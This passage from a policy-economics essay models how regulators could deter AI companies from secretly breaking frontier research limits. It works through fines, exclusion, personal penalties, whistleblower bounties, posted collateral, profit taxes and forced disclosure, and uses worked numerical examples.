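Membership is usually worth more when more of the industry belongs. If its value in the example is 0.8 times the share of frontier computing that the agreement covers, honest companies would join once coverage passes 36 percent with a fine of 1.46, or 48 percent with a fine of 3. An agreement might therefore begin with a modest fine and raise it as more companies join, though cheating would be easier in the early years.

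Small errors matter a great deal in the trillion-dollar example. The table assumes a gain of $491 billion and a 25 percent chance that a company that cheats pays the fine. The last column shows how much membership must be worth, after subtracting the cost of obeying, for an honest company to risk joining.

| Chance of wrongly punishing an honest member | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Smallest net value of membership |
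|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $2.0 trillion | $20 billion |
| 2 percent | $2.1 trillion | $43 billion |
| 5 percent | $2.5 trillion | $123 billion |
| 10 percent | $3.3 trillion | $327 billion |

(These figures treat the whole fine as collectible. Since a company can't lose more than it is worth, bankruptcy limits the loss from a wrongful fine just as it limits deterrence.)

Whether membership is worth $123 billion depends on how dangerous the directors think a race would be. In Gan's most dangerous scenario, a company worth 200 if no catastrophe occurs has an expected value of 120 if everyone keeps to a 5 percent research limit, and 50 in an all-out race. In the same proportions, the agreement would be worth $525 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion, provided that the agreement would collapse if the company refused to join. Directors who believed this would accept even a 10 percent risk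 of wrongful punishment. Directors who saw no danger in racing, who also have the most to gain from cheating, would get little from the agreement, so even a small risk of being ruined by a wrongful punishment would keep them out.

Companies cannot opt out of a law that applies to everyone, but mistakes in enforcing it still do harm. A company facing a possible $2 trillion fine might give up useful safety work that an inspector could mistake for capability research, or move its research to another country.

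A stricter standard of proof would help with this and weaken deterrence only slightly. Suppose it reduced the chance of punishing an honest company from 5 percent to 1 percent, and the chance of punishing a cheat from 25 percent to 20 percent. The smallest fine that deters cheating would rise from $2.5 trillion to $2.6 trillion, while the net value required of membership would fall from $123 billion to $26 billion.

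## Sanctions that could exceed the gain where a fine cannot

A fine takes a fixed amount of money, however much a company hopes to gain from winning the race. Exclusion takes away the company's own chance of winning, for example by ending its licence to train frontier models or cutting off its computing power. Directors who expect to gain more from winning therefore have more to lose from exclusion.

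### The threshold for exclusion

Write V_c for what a company is worth to its directors if it complies, and V_v for what it is worth if it breaks the limit and escapes punishment. Suppose that a violator loses everything if the authorities catch it. A violation is then worth (1 − p)V_v, and it stops paying once

p ≥ 1 − V_c/V_v.

The company in the running example is worth $1.5 trillion if it complies and $1.99 trillion if it gains a year's head start. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1.5/1.99, or about 25 percent. A fine equal to the company's entire value would have the same threshold, but the company would have to raise the money to pay it.

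The size of the prize matters much less for exclusion than for a fine. If directors value the prize at $20 trillion instead of $2.25 trillion, the required fine at a 25 percent chance of punishment rises from $2.0 trillion to $17 trillion, while the exclusion threshold rises only from 25 to 37 percent. At $133 trillion, the value of a tenth of world output forever, the fine is $116 trillion and the threshold is 39 percent. The threshold never passes 40 percent. When the prize is very large, the ordinary business hardly matters, so V_c/V_v is close to the ratio of the two chances of winning, 33 percent and 55 percent.

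Beliefs about those chances matter more. Suppose N equal companies have no ordinary business and run a strict winner-take-all race. A company that complies wins with probability 1/N, and one that cheats and escapes is certain to win, so the threshold is 1 − 1/N, or 50 percent for two companies, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. A director who thinks a six-month lead makes victory 90 percent likely is close to this view. For that director, the threshold is 50 percent even with the company's $0.75 trillion ordinary business at stake.

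A government might take away only the right to train frontier models and leave the ordinary business alone. If q_c and q_v are the chances of winning with and without compliance, the condition becomes

p ≥ 1 − q_c/q_v.

This threshold, 40 percent in the example, does not depend on the value of the prize, so a regulator could use it without estimating that value. In practice the business would lose some value without new models, which would lower the threshold towards 25 percent.

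A temporary suspension is milder still. A two-year suspension would turn a one-year lead into a one-year deficit and leave the company with a 17 percent chance of winning. The table gives the lowest probability of punishment that would deter a company from taking a one-year head start.

| Sanction | Prize of $2.25 trillion | Prize of $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of $250 billion | Impossible | Impossible |
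| Two-year suspension | 57 percent | 57 percent |
| Four-year suspension | 42 percent | 42 percent |
| Permanent exclusion, business intact | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Permanent exclusion and a $250 billion fine | 33 percent | 39 percent |
| Loss of the whole company | 25 percent | 37 percent |

If the probability of punishment is 25 percent, the middle estimate, only losing the whole company deters the violation, and only if directors value the prize as the market does. If the probability is 50 percent, the high estimate, every sanction except the fine and the two-year suspension deters it.

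Exclusion is weakest against companies with little to lose, such as Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no revenue. If a company with no ordinary business could gain a one-year head start by cheating, the chance of exclusion needed to deter it is 27 percent if it begins a year ahead of two level rivals, 40 percent if it is level with them, 49 percent if it is a year behind and 57 percent if it is three years behind. A company that is behind but has a large ordinary business is easier to deter. If it is a year behind and has the same $0.75 trillion business as the company in the example, the threshold is again 25 percent. In a strict winner-take-all race, a company with a 5 percent chance of winning that could guarantee a win by cheating would need to face a 95 percent chance of exclusion.

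### Whether exclusion would come in time

A company that has already won may be able to ignore an order to stop, or may have become too useful for the government to shut down. Even if punishment always came in time, the middle estimates for detection, proof and appeal would put its probability at 39 percent, just below the threshold for an exclusion that leaves the company's ordinary business intact.

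Governments can act quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that foreign nationals, including its own employees, could not use its Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models without a licence. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality that fast, so it shut both models down for everyone. Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to write code for attacking software, although more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

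The department lifted the controls on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release and to share information about successful attacks on its safeguards. The government kept the right to reimpose the controls but gave no criteria for doing so.

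It is encouraging that the government could act quickly in this episode, since it didn't need a trial. But the order restricted the use of two models and did not forbid Anthropic to train others. The government also relented in less than three weeks, and by November investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Directors may therefore expect any future exclusion to be short. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the government would carry out its threat, they will halve the probability of punishment in their calculations.

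Even a short halt would be a substantial penalty if it applied to research. For the company in the example, losing 18 days in the race would lower its chance of winning by about one percentage point, and that point is worth $22 billion. This is about six times the largest yearly fine in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

A long exclusion would face political opposition. In August 2026 five senators complained to the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was giving customers reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models. Excluding a leading American developer would draw a stronger version of the same complaint.

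The United States also has no frontier training licence to revoke. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced that July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), but secretly doing too much research might not cause one. Cutting off computing power would be simpler against Anthropic, which rents much of its capacity from a few suppliers, than against Google, which owns data centers and designs its own chips.

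Rivals would press the government to exclude a cheating company. In the example, each of the two rivals has a 22 percent chance of winning if the cheating succeeds and a 50 percent chance if the cheating company is excluded. That difference is worth about $620 billion to each rival, which gives them a strong reason to look for evidence, but also to make false accusations. An honest company with a 5 percent chance of being wrongly excluded would lose $75 billion on average. Because compliance would then be worth less, the threshold for deterring the company from cheating would rise from 25 to 28 percent.

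### Penalties for the people who decide

A company's gain from cheating is shared among all its shareholders, but only a few people decide whether to cheat, and most of them own a tiny part of the company. A research manager with $20 million in shares would gain about $6.5 million from a violation that made the company a third more valuable. If the chance of punishment were 25 percent, a personal penalty of $26 million would be enough to offset that gain, while the company's penalty would have to be $2.0 trillion. Clawing back the manager's shares, by then worth $26.5 million, would just cover the personal penalty.

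Prison and lifetime bans from the industry add a loss that isn't limited by what a court can collect from the manager. Personal penalties also only have to outweigh the manager's own gain, which is much smaller than the company's gain (G in Becker's formula). If the manager would pay $50 million to avoid prison, the threat of losing both their shares and their freedom is enough to deter them at a 9 percent chance of punishment, slightly below even the low estimate. Spencer Fane credits criminal penalties with securing Anthropic's compliance in June, when no court had ruled.

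The company can undo much of the deterrent effect of penalties on individuals by paying people to take the risk. If 50 employees each wanted $50 million to join a forbidden project, the company would pay $2.5 billion, or half of 1 percent of its gain. A law could forbid the company to reimburse fines, but a bonus paid in advance looks much like a valued researcher's ordinary pay, although 50 sudden bonuses of that size would give an inspector a reason to ask questions. Senior executives could also keep their instructions vague and leave a junior manager to take the blame.

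Founders are harder to deter than managers. A founder who owns 2 percent of the company stands to gain about $10 billion, and may care about other things more than the money. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra value that developers place on winning when they think a rival's system would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who sincerely believed that about a rival might risk prison, but would still need help from employees who might not take that risk.

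### Paying people to report violations

In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system in which fines punish nearly all crimes, everyone carries enough insurance to pay them, and private bounty hunters find and prosecute offenders for a reward. The fine equals the harm from the offence divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. Because the insurer pays the fine, it has a reason to watch its clients, and it can agree with them on whatever monitoring or punishment works best.

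*fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, a LessWrong post whose author calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme", applies fine-insured bounties to AI research. Each offender's fine would go to whoever reported them, so an employee with 100 guilty colleagues could collect 100 fines. The risk of being reported would therefore grow with the size of the project. Insurers would also act on suspicion alone, for instance by charging more to a customer who had bought a lot of AI chips.

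Bounties raise p, the probability of punishment, mainly by making detection more likely. In the earlier example of 50 employees who know about a violation, a 2 percent chance that each reports it gives a 64 percent chance of discovery. If a reward raises each employee's chance of reporting to 5 percent, the chance of discovery rises to 92 percent. With the middle estimates for the other steps, p is then 34 percent. The required fine falls only from about $2.0 trillion to $1.5 trillion, but 34 percent is well above the threshold for taking away the whole company.

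A large reward would also make it expensive for the company to keep its employees quiet. Suppose the government offers $10 billion to the first person who brings proof. To match that for all 50 employees, the company would have to pay $500 billion, more than its entire gain. If only ten people knew the secret, the reward would have to be about $50 billion to have the same effect. Loyalty and fear would still keep some people quiet, but the company could no longer buy silence for a small part of the profit.

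Hanson's formula gives absurdly large fines when the harm is human extinction. *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, published on Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates the scheme, multiplies $10 million per life by 8.2 billion people. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then does $82 billion of expected harm, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance does $82 trillion. Dividing the smaller figure by a 25 percent chance of detection raises it to $328 billion.

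According to the website, deterrence doesn't need such sums. A gifted student choosing a career would not see a $1 million fine as a bargain just because the theoretical fine is $82 billion, and would take one of the many other good jobs available. Some people might treat a single fine as the price of a few more months of work, so bounty hunters could file again for each new period, up to $1 million per person per day. At that rate, a company with 1,000 researchers would owe $365 billion over a year, about three quarters of the gain in the example.

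This is persuasive about new recruits but less so about researchers already at frontier developers. Some of them may have shares worth far more than $1 million and an employer willing to pay the fine for them. The daily version avoids that problem, but it again involves sums that few companies could pay. According to the website, individuals who can't pay an extinction bounty would go to ordinary jail.

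Insurance is the least workable part of the scheme for a frontier developer. A fair premium against a 25 percent chance of a $2 trillion fine would be $500 billion, and no insurer could cover the loss. If the government capped the fine at what insurers could pay, it would deter less. Rewards for informants don't depend on insurance, and Extinction Bounties points to existing American programs that pay people who report securities fraud and fraud against the government. The paper also lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects among the drawbacks. A reward of $10 billion would make all three worse, since an employee could start a forbidden experiment to report it.

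### Money posted in advance

A government could ask an AI developer to deposit collateral with an independent custodian before any violation occurs. The custodian would return the collateral if the developer followed the rules and give it to the government if the developer broke them. The developer couldn't spend the collateral or hide it in a subsidiary, and the custodian could pay the government even if the developer had become too powerful to sue.

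Suppose the company in the example posts all of its $250 billion in cash. If forfeiture is immediate and final, the probability of punishment depends only on detection and proof, and the middle estimates put it at 49 percent. The expected loss is then $122 billion, which deters a head start of up to about three months. An ordinary fine of the same size, with its 25 percent chance of punishment, deters a head start of less than two months.

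Tan works out how much collateral would make developers as cautious as society would want. The model has two developers, and a catastrophe costs each of them D, whichever one causes it. Because a developer suffers that loss even if its rival is the one to deploy an unsafe system, the fear of catastrophe gives it no reason to let the rival go first. If deployment costs I and the system is safe with probability π, a developer in a winner-take-all race deploys once the prize is worth

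I/π.

A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth

(I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

With a cost I of 1, a loss D of 100 each and a probability π of 0.8 that the system is safe, the developer deploys if the prize is at least 1.25, while the planner deploys only if it is at least 51.25. If the developer posts collateral K, which it loses if the system proves unsafe, its threshold rises to (I + (1 − π)K)/π. This equals the planner's threshold when K is 2D, or 200 in the example.

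Tan accepts that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, but notes that smaller sums still help. Collateral of 20 would raise the developer's threshold from 1.25 to 6.25. Less collateral is needed if the developer forfeits it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not the system turns out to be unsafe. Tan recommends this rule, although in the equations the developer loses the collateral only when the system is unsafe. If forfeiture is certain, the collateral needed is 2(1 − π)D, or 40 in the example. Developers still could not post that much, because D is measured in hundreds of trillions of dollars.

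Forfeiture must happen before any disaster, because a penalty imposed after the harm, or even just after a long trial, may come too late for anyone to collect. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil observes in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that nobody can sue after human extinction or the collapse of the courts, and that no plausible insurance policy would cover the deaths of a million people.

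Tan also warns that a developer might regard the collateral as a "rational price to pay for total strategic dominance". Collateral is expensive even for honest companies. If shareholders expect 12 percent a year and the custodian earns 4 percent, locking up $250 billion costs $20 billion a year. Google could probably afford that, but a start-up could not enter the race. Some regulators might welcome both effects, since money held by a custodian can't buy chips.

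### Making the prize smaller

Taxes and profit sharing lower G by shrinking the prize. A tax of 78 percent, Norway's rate on oil profits, would reduce the example company's gain from $491 billion to $108 billion. At a 25 percent chance of punishment, the required fine would still be $432 billion. For a $250 billion fine to deter the company, the tax would have to be 87 percent.

A high tax on the prize makes exclusion much more effective, because the ordinary business becomes a larger share of what the company could lose. A 78 percent tax lowers the threshold for taking away the whole company from 25 to 11 percent. Even for directors who expect a $20 trillion prize, it lowers the threshold from 37 to 30 percent.

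Giving the money to the losers reduces the incentive to cheat by more than giving it to the government does, because it also raises the payoff from losing. If the winner of a three-company race passes 30 percent of the prize to its two rivals, the difference between winning and losing shrinks by 45 percent. For the $250 billion fine to work, the winner would have to share 58 percent of the prize. The Windfall Clause takes far less, under 1 percent of a company's profits when those profits equal 1 percent of world output. In Tan's model, with the same numbers as before, the runner-up would need to receive 49 percent of the prize before developers became as patient as the planner.

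A smaller prize would also give companies less reason to race. When Gan cuts the prize by two thirds and changes nothing else in the contest model, three competing labs choose to put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Companies that wanted to do less capability research would gain less from breaking a limit on it.

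But the tax is due only after a developer wins, and one that expects to be beyond the government's reach by then will ignore it, just as it will ignore a late exclusion. A national tax also doesn't apply to foreign developers, and it reduces the reward for everything useful a winner might do with the technology. Nor is money most of the prize for a founder who mainly wants to keep a less careful rival from winning.

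### Making a head start worth less

A rule that binds every developer equally leaves their relative positions unchanged, but a developer that secretly breaks it still improves its odds of winning. The value of that secret advance depends on how long it lasts. Suppose inspectors detect a violation after two months and the government lets rivals resume full-speed research a month later. If the rivals then match the violator's pace, its lead stays at three months instead of growing to twelve, and its gain falls from $491 billion to $116 billion.

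The longer a limit has been in force, the faster the response to a violation has to be. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, inspectors who took ten months to notice a violation would be quick enough at the start but too late a year later. Between equally capable countries, an agreement can last only if a cheat needs a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. Frontier companies are close in capability, so this condition may be hard to meet.

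The threat to let rivals resume must also be credible. In Gan's example, a country that restarts its program recovers strategic influence worth 1.2 and loses 0.8 to extra spending and danger, so it has a reason to carry out the threat. A regulator gains no such influence, and a false alarm could start a race nobody intended. Suspending the violator while its rivals catch up under the limit would close the gap without extra research, so it seems the better choice if the government can enforce it.

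Publishing research results immediately would go further. In Gan's contest model, it would end the contest and make each of the three labs bear the full danger of its own research, because its findings would speed up all three. The labs would then choose to put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the most dangerous stretch of development would take 69 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

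A company that breaks a research limit in secret is unlikely to publish the results, so a duty to publish needs inspectors as much as the limit does. A regulator could instead make a convicted violator hand its findings to its rivals. That would take back more of the gain than deleting the model, since the company's engineers would no longer be the only ones who knew what had worked. But forced disclosure can't deter anyone on its own, because at worst it leaves the violator even with its rivals, where it would have been if it had complied. The regulator would have to add a fine or a suspension.

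Openness also has dangers. Tan points out that a developer that learns a rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system, and so recommends combining transparency with shared profits. Published findings would also reach foreign developers that domestic rules don't bind. A government could require that findings be shared only with companies under its jurisdiction, but it would then have to stop the findings from leaking abroad.
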